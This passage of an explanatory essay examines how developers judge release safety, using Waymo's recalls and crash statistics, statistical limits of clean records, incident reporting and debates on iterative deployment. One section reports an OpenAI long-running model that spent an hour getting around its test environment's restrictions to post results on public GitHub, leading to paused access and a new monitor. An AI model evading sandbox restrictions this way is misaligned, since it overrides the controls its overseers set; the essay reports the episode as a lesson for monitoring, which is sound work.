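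Waymo described the defect in the new recall as entering and continuing in closed freeway lanes under unusual circumstances. Defined that narrowly, the fault could be new, and the June repair might have fixed everything it was meant to fix. California's regulator saw recurring incursions into construction zones, a definition that is more useful to road workers.

### Restricting use until a repair is ready

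Finding a cause can take weeks, and until then a developer can limit where or when the system operates. Waymo did this after an empty car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car had detected that the water might be too deep but slowed down instead of stopping. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

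The restriction required neither new software nor a full understanding of the fault, but it protects people only where Waymo can predict floods. A rule based on the weather forecast would not cover flooding from a burst water main on a dry day, so the car still has to learn to stop for floodwater.

Waymo's five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 show both kinds of response:

| Recall filed | Defect | Vehicles | Response at the time of filing |
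|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Leaving a stopped school bus too soon | 3,067 | Software repair complete |
| May 2026 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Restricted use, with software in development |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restricted use, with new software being installed |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with software in development |
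| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | Software repair complete |

The table is useful for seeing where Waymo chose to restrict its service. The company limited freeway driving after six incidents in April and again after seven in May, but kept driving near Austin's schools. The number of recalls is a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are, since a company that readily reports faults will have more recalls, and Waymo's overall crash record is good.

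The district had asked Waymo to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Stopping for more than eight hours a day would have been expensive and would have inconvenienced passengers, and Waymo believed its cars were already better than human drivers around buses. But the remaining risk fell on children, who had no say. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. Either would have reduced the risk while Waymo tested whether its repair worked.

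A restriction also removes the evidence that would show whether a repair works. Cars that stay off freeways can't enter freeway construction zones, so a month without incidents doesn't test the new software there. Before a restriction is lifted, the developer can test the repair in simulation, then on closed roads, and then on real freeways with a safety driver. California's restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The regulator's decision will be much easier if Waymo can provide results from each stage.

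### Learning from other companies' failures

Other developers of driverless cars had no way to learn of the school-bus fault when Waymo did, so they could not test their own software for it then. Waymo logged its first known case on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report of an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. It is unclear whether these were the same event. Waymo's explanation of the cause became public only with the recall in December.

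US rules already require companies to report certain crashes of automated cars. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are much more common than accidents, and developers can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send voluntary incident reports to the well-established Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed the system over to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability, so people have less reason to hide a mistake. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator.

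Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that systems rarely combine learning from mistakes with holding companies to account, because the two purposes require different designs. People report more freely if they don't expect a fine, but a company that has harmed someone should not escape the consequences by reporting it. They therefore suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

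American transport has such a division between NHTSA, which can push Waymo into a recall, and the NTSB, which can only make recommendations. The NTSB usually addresses each recommendation to a particular company or regulator, but the rest of the industry can learn from it too. Koopman expects the NTSB's final report on the Austin incidents 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026. The report may be the first detailed public explanation of the later failures, but a rival waiting for it could release several new software versions in the meantime.

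Volunteers and non-profit groups run public databases of incidents involving all kinds of AI systems. The AI Incident Database (2026) has an entry on the 13 construction-zone events of April and May, which its editors based on Waymo's recall filing. Entries like this make incidents easier to find, but they can't explain a cause that the company hasn't disclosed. Wei and Heim conclude that these databases often lack the information developers need to learn from incidents, and that better ones would need cooperation from industry and government. In eight of the nine industries they studied, other reporting systems exist alongside independent databases.

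They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments all contribute information about pesticide accidents, because none of them sees the whole problem. The school-bus case supports this advice, since Waymo had its software's records, the district had the cameras, and the remote assistant's answer became public through the NTSB. Wei and Heim's study compares how reporting systems are designed but does not measure how many accidents they prevent.

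Some governments now require reports. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty had not yet taken effect when Wei and Heim reviewed the law in November 2025. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

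California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. It also creates a channel for the public to report them. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They mainly involve catastrophic risks, deaths or injuries that follow a loss of control or a theft of model weights, and models that dangerously deceive their developers. The flattering GPT-4o update and the faults in Claude's servers probably would not have qualified, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of them voluntarily.

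## Combining the evidence in a decision to release

Waymo answered doubts about its school-bus repair by saying it had received no citations since March. A clean record like this is often the simplest argument for releasing a system or keeping it in service, but the strength of that argument depends on how many chances the system had to fail.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a chatbot has a dangerous failure in a share p of its conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of n conversations in a row without the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% and the developer still sees n clean conversations, the true rate is probably lower than p. The limit of what the developer can rule out with 95% confidence is therefore the rate at which

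(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a failure happens less than once in ten million conversations, a developer needs 30 million clean ones. How long that takes depends on traffic:

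| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed | Heater shop (1,000 a day) | Large service (10 million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years | 3 days |

These are minimum figures. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the developer needs 47 million conversations. A grader also has to check every conversation, and if it recognises only half of the failures, the developer needs 60 million conversations with no detected failures to support the same claim.

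*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

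In a mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it on the road in large numbers. Jones's 100,000 cars would show only whether a car already in mass use had been safe.

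### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger:

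| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row rests on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, the true figure for Waymo is very probably below eight. Waymo uses an exact method rather than the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, which ranged from 5 to 30 billion miles, for relying on the normal distribution.

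Waymo's crash data comes from reports it must file with NHTSA and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

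The choice of unit matters even more than the correction. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the total mileage includes both vehicles' miles. Waymo therefore compares crashed vehicles per mile. Dividing the number of human crashes by miles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

An outside study supports the main finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall crash rates as 1.28 per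 million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The researchers had to make many judgements to reach this result. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes, from all companies, were serious enough for a person to report. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left. Their results also varied widely by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer, but it covers only injury crashes.

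Critics also dispute the human benchmark for Waymo's cars because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars, across 25 million miles, than for recent models driven by people. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised another limit, that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

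Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, covers both Waymo's crash record and California's decision to bar the company's cars from freeways as an imminent hazard. The two are compatible because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison, and because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not add to the crash count.

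### Why the evidence ages

Waymo used many versions of its software over those 271 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions, because the cars may have changed since they drove many of those miles.

The alternative is to count only the miles of the current version. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so a version that stays in use for 12 weeks covers about 48 million. Even if there were no deaths, that would show only that the death rate was below about six per 100 million miles, nearly six times the human average. The formula used earlier for a doubled failure rate implies that the whole fleet would need about 12 million miles, or three weeks, to detect a doubling in the rate of injury crashes. Detecting a doubling in the much lower rate of serious injuries would take about 730 million miles,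 or three and a half years, and the version would be out of use long before then.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines reliability growth models as a way around this problem. Engineers test a program, repair the fault they find and test again, and the failure rate usually falls. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling rates and predicts the rate after the latest repair, so the engineers don't have to start counting again from zero. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six successive versions.

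Butler and Finelli of NASA extended that curve to the standard for a flight-control system, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. To meet it, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing would take so long because the faults that remain are the ones that appear most rarely, so each takes longer to find than the one before. This applies to any system, though nobody expects a chatbot to be this reliable. The curve also assumes that repairs and updates don't create new faults, but Waymo's August 2025 software did.

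Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in 1993 using Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. Strigini summarises it with a new airliner as the example. If the makers want to claim less than one accident in a billion hours, the limited flying they can do before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence they already had.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that offline tests leave a 5% chance that an update has introduced a certain fault, and the developer then sees 300,000 clean conversations:

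| If present, the fault appears once in | Chance of a clean run despite the fault | Remaining chance that the fault is there |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 conversations | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1 million conversations | 74% | 3.8% |
| 10 million conversations | 97% | 4.9% |

Live use has almost ruled out the most common of these faults but has barely changed the figure for the rarest. Nearly all of the developer's confidence about the rarest fault still comes from whatever justified the original 5%.

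The method also lets a developer reuse some of the evidence from the previous version. If that version never had the fault and the update is small, the starting figure might be 1% instead of 5%. Strigini writes that he and his colleagues have refined the reasoning to allow for changes in a car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove. For learned systems, it is hard to justify calling an update small, since OpenAI's reward for one optional personality also made goblins appear in answers unrelated to that personality.

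Waymo also defends its pooled record by arguing that its release process shows that a new version is safe enough, and that the record confirms that the process works. This is reasonable, but it makes each release a single trial. If a company's last 20 releases had no serious regression, the rule of three applies to those 20 releases, not to 271 million miles, and leaves up to a 14% chance of a serious regression in the next one. Strigini describes the same problem for aircraft regulators, who can see that most large airliners have had few accidents but have to decide whether a new type is one of the rare exceptions.

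Safety evidence would continuously go out of date if a system kept learning from its users after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies people. Most users who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, without anyone attacking it. After six months, the pre-release test results no longer describe the model in use.

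The article, from January 2026, notes that the leading models did not yet learn this way at scale. It suggests limiting how far a model may drift before somebody has to test it again, logging what it learns, and replacing one-off approval with continuous certification. Even so, there would be a limit to how long a clean record could get. If only the last 30 days still describe the model, a service with ten million conversations a day could never rule out failures rarer than one in 100 million, and the heater shop could never rule out failures rarer than one in 10,000.

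### When checks share a blind spot

Because each source of evidence leaves gaps, developers combine several. Suppose a candidate has ten serious faults. The regression suite catches six, replay catches half of the remaining four, and a small live trial catches half of the remaining two. One fault gets through:

10 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The multiplication is valid only if the stages miss faults independently, so that replay is as likely to catch a fault the suite missed as any other. Suppose replay and the live trial can each catch five of the ten faults, but all five are among the six that the suite catches. Then the two later stages catch nothing new, and four faults get through.

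A shared grader produces this kind of overlap. Suppose all three stages use a grader that can't recognise two of the ten faults. The suite still catches six and the later stages can still catch five each, but only from the other eight. Even if the stages are otherwise unrelated, the expected number that gets through is

2 + 8 × (2/8) × (3/8) × (3/8) ≈ 2.3

Adding a fourth stage as good as replay would have halved the original figure, from 1 to 0.5. With the shared grader, it would only reduce the figure from 2.3 to 2.1, because nearly all the remaining faults are ones the grader can't detect. Using a different grader would therefore help more than adding another stage.

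A category of failure that nobody has considered has the same effect. Neither OpenAI's stored tests nor its live trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o measured sycophancy, so even together they provided no evidence about it.

Tests written by separate teams may still miss the same faults. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If two such versions failed independently, both would fail on about one input in two million. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The experiment was about programs, not tests, but test writers may also overlook the same difficult cases.

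Overlap can also make developers think they have found everything. A common way to estimate the total number of faults is to multiply the numbers found by two searches, then divide by the number found by both. If the suite finds six faults and replay finds five, with three in common, the estimate is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. But if the suite has already found all five of the replay faults, the estimate is 6 × 5 / 5 = 6, and the developer concludes that none are left even if there are four more.

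A better check is to plant faults, as Ren and Ahn did with their gate, and record which stages catch each one. The planted faults have to vary in kind, or they will cover only the failures their inventors had already thought of. Developers can also trace each real incident back to find out why every stage missed it.

### Three companies' release rules

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company turns all this evidence into a decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that its reviewers apply to each candidate:

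| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have dealt with them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system has passed the tests for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software responds when other road users do something dangerous |
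| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates by severity, against human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop, slow down or get stranded where they shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
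| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each bug, assuming its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new hazards in live service and act on them |

For collision avoidance, Waymo runs the candidate release through stored scenarios in simulation and estimates collisions and serious injuries. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the results also show which scenarios engineers carried over from earlier releases and which they added. The benchmark is a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. This is a higher standard than the one Waymo uses in its public crash record, where it compares its cars with all drivers.

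Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, so reviewers weigh the criteria together. They set targets before each evaluation. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single poor result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. They use data from earlier versions when those versions still behave enough like the candidate.

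Approval can also come with conditions. Waymo can limit a new version to certain weather, install it in stages, give some cities fewer miles than others, or cap the fleet's total mileage. A cap is useful when the tests can't show that a failure is rare enough. If they show only that the rate of serious crashes is at most one in ten million miles, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number to 0.1 or less.

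Waymo does not publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the criteria before every safety-relevant software update. The August 2025 software that drove past stopped school buses therefore presumably met them, including the one on traffic rules.

OpenAI now requires explicit approval of a model's behaviour for each launch. Since the GPT-4o update, testers' doubts can block a launch even after a good live trial, so a single warning carries more weight than it does in Waymo's process. If OpenAI averaged all its results instead, a model's popularity could outweigh those doubts.

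Giving every check a veto blocks more safe releases as checks are added. If ten independent checks each give a false alarm 5% of the time, together they will block about 40% of safe releases. Managers who see that many false alarms may start to overrule them. A sensible middle course is to let any warning pause a release until a specific investigation is done. For GPT-4o, that could have been a quick test for flattery on the old and new versions.

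Anthropic's rules for Claude Code require the broad tests for every prompt change, but require a gradual rollout and a soak period (limited use before wider release) only for changes that could make the model less intelligent. The prompt rule is more robust because it applies automatically. The other depends on someone recognising that a change is risky, and the engineers who wrote the faulty caching code thought they were only making old sessions cheaper to resume.

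A soak period also has to include the conditions that cause trouble. If no user in the trial leaves a session for over an hour and then returns, an extra week provides no evidence about how the system handles that situation.

### Who can stop a release, and what a delay costs

At Waymo, each of the testing methods behind the criteria has an owner who reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. Other staff, independent of those who run the tests, write and challenge the company's case that the whole process works. This separation reduces the risk that people will approve their own work, but everyone involved still works for Waymo.

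OpenAI's account of its new rule doesn't specify who decides whether a tester's unease is serious enough to stop a launch. If that person is also responsible for the launch date, they may feel pressure to go ahead. A company can reduce that pressure by letting a safety lead pause a release alone and requiring several people to agree before it resumes.

Regulators can also stop a release, but they usually do so only after something has gone wrong, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. This is partly because data is lacking. IIHS notes that companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

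The harm a delay causes depends on what happens in the meantime. Waymo estimates that its cars have about 13 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have over the same distance. If so, suspending the whole service for a week would cause about 13 more, assuming people drove all those miles instead. Holding back an update does much less harm because the old version keeps running.

At the rates above, Waymo's cars have about 2.7 injury crashes a week. If an update would cut this by 10%, each week of delay leads to 0.27 extra crashes. If the update instead doubled the rate, it would cause about eight extra crashes in the three weeks of full-fleet driving needed to detect the change. A week of extra testing therefore prevents more crashes than it causes if it catches such a fault in more than about one release in 30.

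Delaying an urgent repair has its own risk, because the old version has a known fault. Waymo was right to release its school-bus repair outside the normal schedule, since every week of extra testing would have kept the faulty software on the road for another week. Narrow repairs also tend to need less testing than updates that change many things, which is a good reason not to bundle the two.

### Mild faults and severe ones

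A service that handles ten million conversations a day might have two faults. One adds a pointless paragraph to one answer in 1,000, and the other gives potentially fatal medical advice in one conversation in ten million. In a live trial with 1% of users, the pointless paragraph would appear about 100 times on the first day, and the dangerous advice about once in 100 days.

For frequent, mild faults, the developer should rely mainly on easy-to-run stored tests, a small live trial and a quick rollback. These faults do users little harm and appear often enough to measure. More offline testing would probably take more effort than preventing the fault is worth.

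A live trial would reveal a rare, severe fault only by letting it harm somebody, and a short trial without incidents would be very weak evidence that the fault is absent. The developer should look for the fault offline by asking experts what could go wrong, simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, and replaying many more conversations about medicines. It should also add safeguards that work even if the fault is still there, such as a separate check on every answer about doses.

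For one of Waymo's twelve criteria, reviewers look at how often new kinds of high-injury situation turn up, which helps them judge how complete the search for these situations is. If engineers are still finding new kinds every week, many probably remain. A falling rate is encouraging if the engineers are still searching as hard and in different places.

The heater shop can divide its work in the same way, leaving tone and refund rules to the automatic suite and a two-day trial while its heater expert spends the whole afternoon on fire hazards. It can also add a fixed rule outside the model that shows a notice to unplug the heater whenever a message mentions smoke, burning or a hot smell, whatever the assistant replies.

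## What is lost when the real world is the only test

The heater shop could skip the replays and the expert's afternoon of work, put each new prompt straight into use, and fix whatever customers complained about. This would be cheap, and it would uncover some faults no offline test would find. Few developers go that far, but many rely on real use to reveal what they haven't tested, and some serious thinkers have argued that this makes society safer.

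### The case for learning by release

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it considers experience with the current one the best preparation for the next. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. In 2019, OpenAI instead expected AI to become powerful in one sudden jump. Developers could only practise for that moment, so it made sense to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, and OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse.

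OpenAI accepts limits to this approach. If a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company says it might give the model only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, an important concession because its argument depends on those lessons applying to later models.

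Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this reasoning favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history, because it had released GPT-2 in stages, with a larger version each time. His worry about the burden of proof is a good one, because if a model can be released until somebody proves it dangerous, a developer that tests less will find less evidence against its own product.

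*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the best recent evidence for OpenAI's policy. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and gave a limited number of its own staff access under monitoring. The model did things that the pre-release tests had not revealed. In one case it was supposed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the task instructions said to post them on the public site GitHub. The restrictions on its test environment blocked this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and restored limited access. It saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks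 after that.

This is a success for limited use with close monitoring. It supports wider release less strongly, because the GitHub episode happened during an internal evaluation, so a long enough test could reveal this kind of persistence if the test environment really was sealed.

### Wildavsky and the cost of foresight

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the most general case for trial and error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He attacked the demand that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. People learn by making errors and correcting them, he argued, so a society that permits no errors stops learning. In his view, proving that no harm will occur requires ruling out one hypothetical danger after another, which is extremely expensive. This uses up resources that people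 could have used to cope with unforeseen dangers, and the poor suffer most from the higher costs.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance, and resilience, the capacity to recover from the unexpected. He wanted society to balance them by guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the others as they came. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops the argument and adds a rule for choosing between the two. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. A regression suite meets both conditions because the developer has already seen the failure and knows the right answer, so skipping it would be a mistake even on Wildavsky's terms.

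His argument also fits staged releases much better than rapid ones. He wanted many small, varied and independent trials, so that a mistake in one would leave the others unharmed, and he opposed relying on any single source of energy. The flattering update to GPT-4o was almost the reverse, because one version reached ChatGPT's users within two days.

Wildavsky thought that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards appear, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short doubts this reading of history, replying that scientists discovered many of these hazards by deliberate study and that governments' monitoring of public health probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement. If so, society became safer partly through anticipation.

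### RAND's estimate of lives lost by waiting

Waiting can also kill people, and *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, tried to estimate how many. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises it. The model projects American road deaths from assumptions about when driverless cars go on sale, how safe they are then, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them, and how much everyone drives. Two of its scenarios are these:

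| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. In all 500 scenarios RAND ran, early release saved more lives in the long term, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

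A rough calculation shows why the result is so consistent. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without driverless cars. When driverless cars do 5% of the driving and are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 200 lives a year. When they do 80% of it and are 90% safer, they save 28,800. Even if the early cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, the 200 extra deaths a year would be small next to the later gain. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that releasing the first cars brings safe cars into wide use sooner, and very little on how safe those first cars are.

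It was reasonable in 2017 to assume that self-driving cars would need mass release to improve rapidly, but Waymo's evidently didn't. They already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the company achieved this with a few thousand cars, a great deal of simulation and no sales to the public. Mass release is still necessary to save hundreds of thousands of lives, so RAND's argument remains a reason not to keep such cars off the road once they are this good.

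The chosen threshold is also hard to apply in practice because, as RAND acknowledges, there is no accepted way to tell when a car has passed it. By the formula used earlier for changes in a failure rate, confirming a death rate 10% below the human one would take about 55 billion miles, some 200 times what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Confirming the same reduction in injuries, which are more common, would still take about 800 million miles. A regulator who adopts the 10% rule therefore has to take the developer's other evidence largely on trust.

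Kalra thought the right threshold was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. Her husband was co-founder and president of a company developing driverless vehicles, which RAND states had no influence on the report. In the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) suggest asking how policy could encourage rapid learning, which is a more useful question than how good the first car must be. Part of the answer is to make sure developers can learn from real use, which is surprisingly hard without other tests.

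### Failures that teach the developer nothing

When a released system fails, nobody can put the old version into the same conversation to see whether it would have done better. The heater shop's shortened prompt missed the smell in seven of ten reruns. If the old prompt misses it in one of ten, the change of prompt accounts for about six in every seven such failures. A shop with only the customer's complaint can't work this out. It might restore a prompt that was no better, or blame the customer for mentioning the smell so late.

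Replays and A/B tests can recover much of what is lost, but only if somebody has kept the old version running and recorded the right things before the failure happens. Even then, a replay may not reproduce the failure. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's failures to test new safeguards, it noted that the model might not repeat the unwanted action because of randomness and flaws in the reconstructed environment.

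Other failures never come to the developer's attention. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 people bad tax advice and is rude to 100 others. If one in 500 of those given bad advice notices and complains, and half of those treated rudely complain, the developer receives two complaints about tax and 50 about rudeness. A team that ranks problems by number of complaints will fix the rudeness first. When people enjoy a fault, such as GPT-4o's flattery, their feedback can even favour it.

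Customers may abandon a product over rudeness or slow replies, but they can't react to a mistake they don't recognise. Developers can look for hidden faults themselves, and OpenAI credits monitoring for the discovery of its long-running model's behaviour. But monitoring of this kind is a form of testing, with graders that somebody has to design and check, so its success doesn't support relying on users' reactions.

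### Risks to people who never agreed

A driver who switches on a driving system accepts a risk in return for a benefit, but the pupils getting off a school bus in Austin had not agreed to that risk. Because other people bear part of the risk, the developer can learn little from the driver's satisfaction about whether it was worth taking.

People don't consent to sharing the road with human drivers either. Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that asking every affected person for consent is unworkable, because developers often can't identify them all and any one of them could veto something that would benefit millions. With a new technology, the information a reasonable person would want before agreeing may not exist yet. He concludes that society needs some kind of collective approval instead, along with protection for those who would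 lose out.

Wildavsky's theory is weakest here. He held that the stability of a whole society depends on its parts taking risks, and he counted total benefits and harms. Short objects that this gives too little attention to who the parts are. Vague future benefits are unlikely to reassure someone whose life another person's error may damage, and people care about fairness as well as safety.

The same problem arises when a company defends the safety of its cars by citing an average. Suppose a new system cuts deaths among car occupants from 100 to 60 but raises deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 40. Total deaths fall from 120 to 100, but the risk to pedestrians doubles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* therefore adds regulatory, legal and wider ethical questions to the technical question of whether a car reaches some level of safety.

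### Failures that spread and harm that lasts

A developer who finds a fault offline can repair it before anyone else knows it exists. If the fault first appears in public, a hostile user may learn of it at the same time as the developer, or earlier, and others can copy what they see. The results that OpenAI's model posted on GitHub, which contained a better way of training a small language model, are a harmless example of how fast this happens. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cited it. If the post had described a way to break into computers, closing it would have been just as ineffective.

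Publicity also helps defenders, because other developers can then check their own systems. This is a strong reason to disclose a fault after repairing it, but not a reason to let the public discover it, since a developer that finds the fault first can still publish it later.

The most serious loss is the chance to prevent harms that can't be corrected afterwards. Trial and error depends on correcting mistakes, and *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes conditions in which correction fails: the trial affects a very large area, the harm is irreversible, evidence arrives late, or there are too many possible sources of trouble to watch. Persuasive evidence about the pesticide DDT, for example, took some 25 years to accumulate. Delay is worse when a product is growing fast. If the number of users doubles every three months and a harm takes two years to become visible, 256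 times as many people are using the product by the time the first users show signs of harm.

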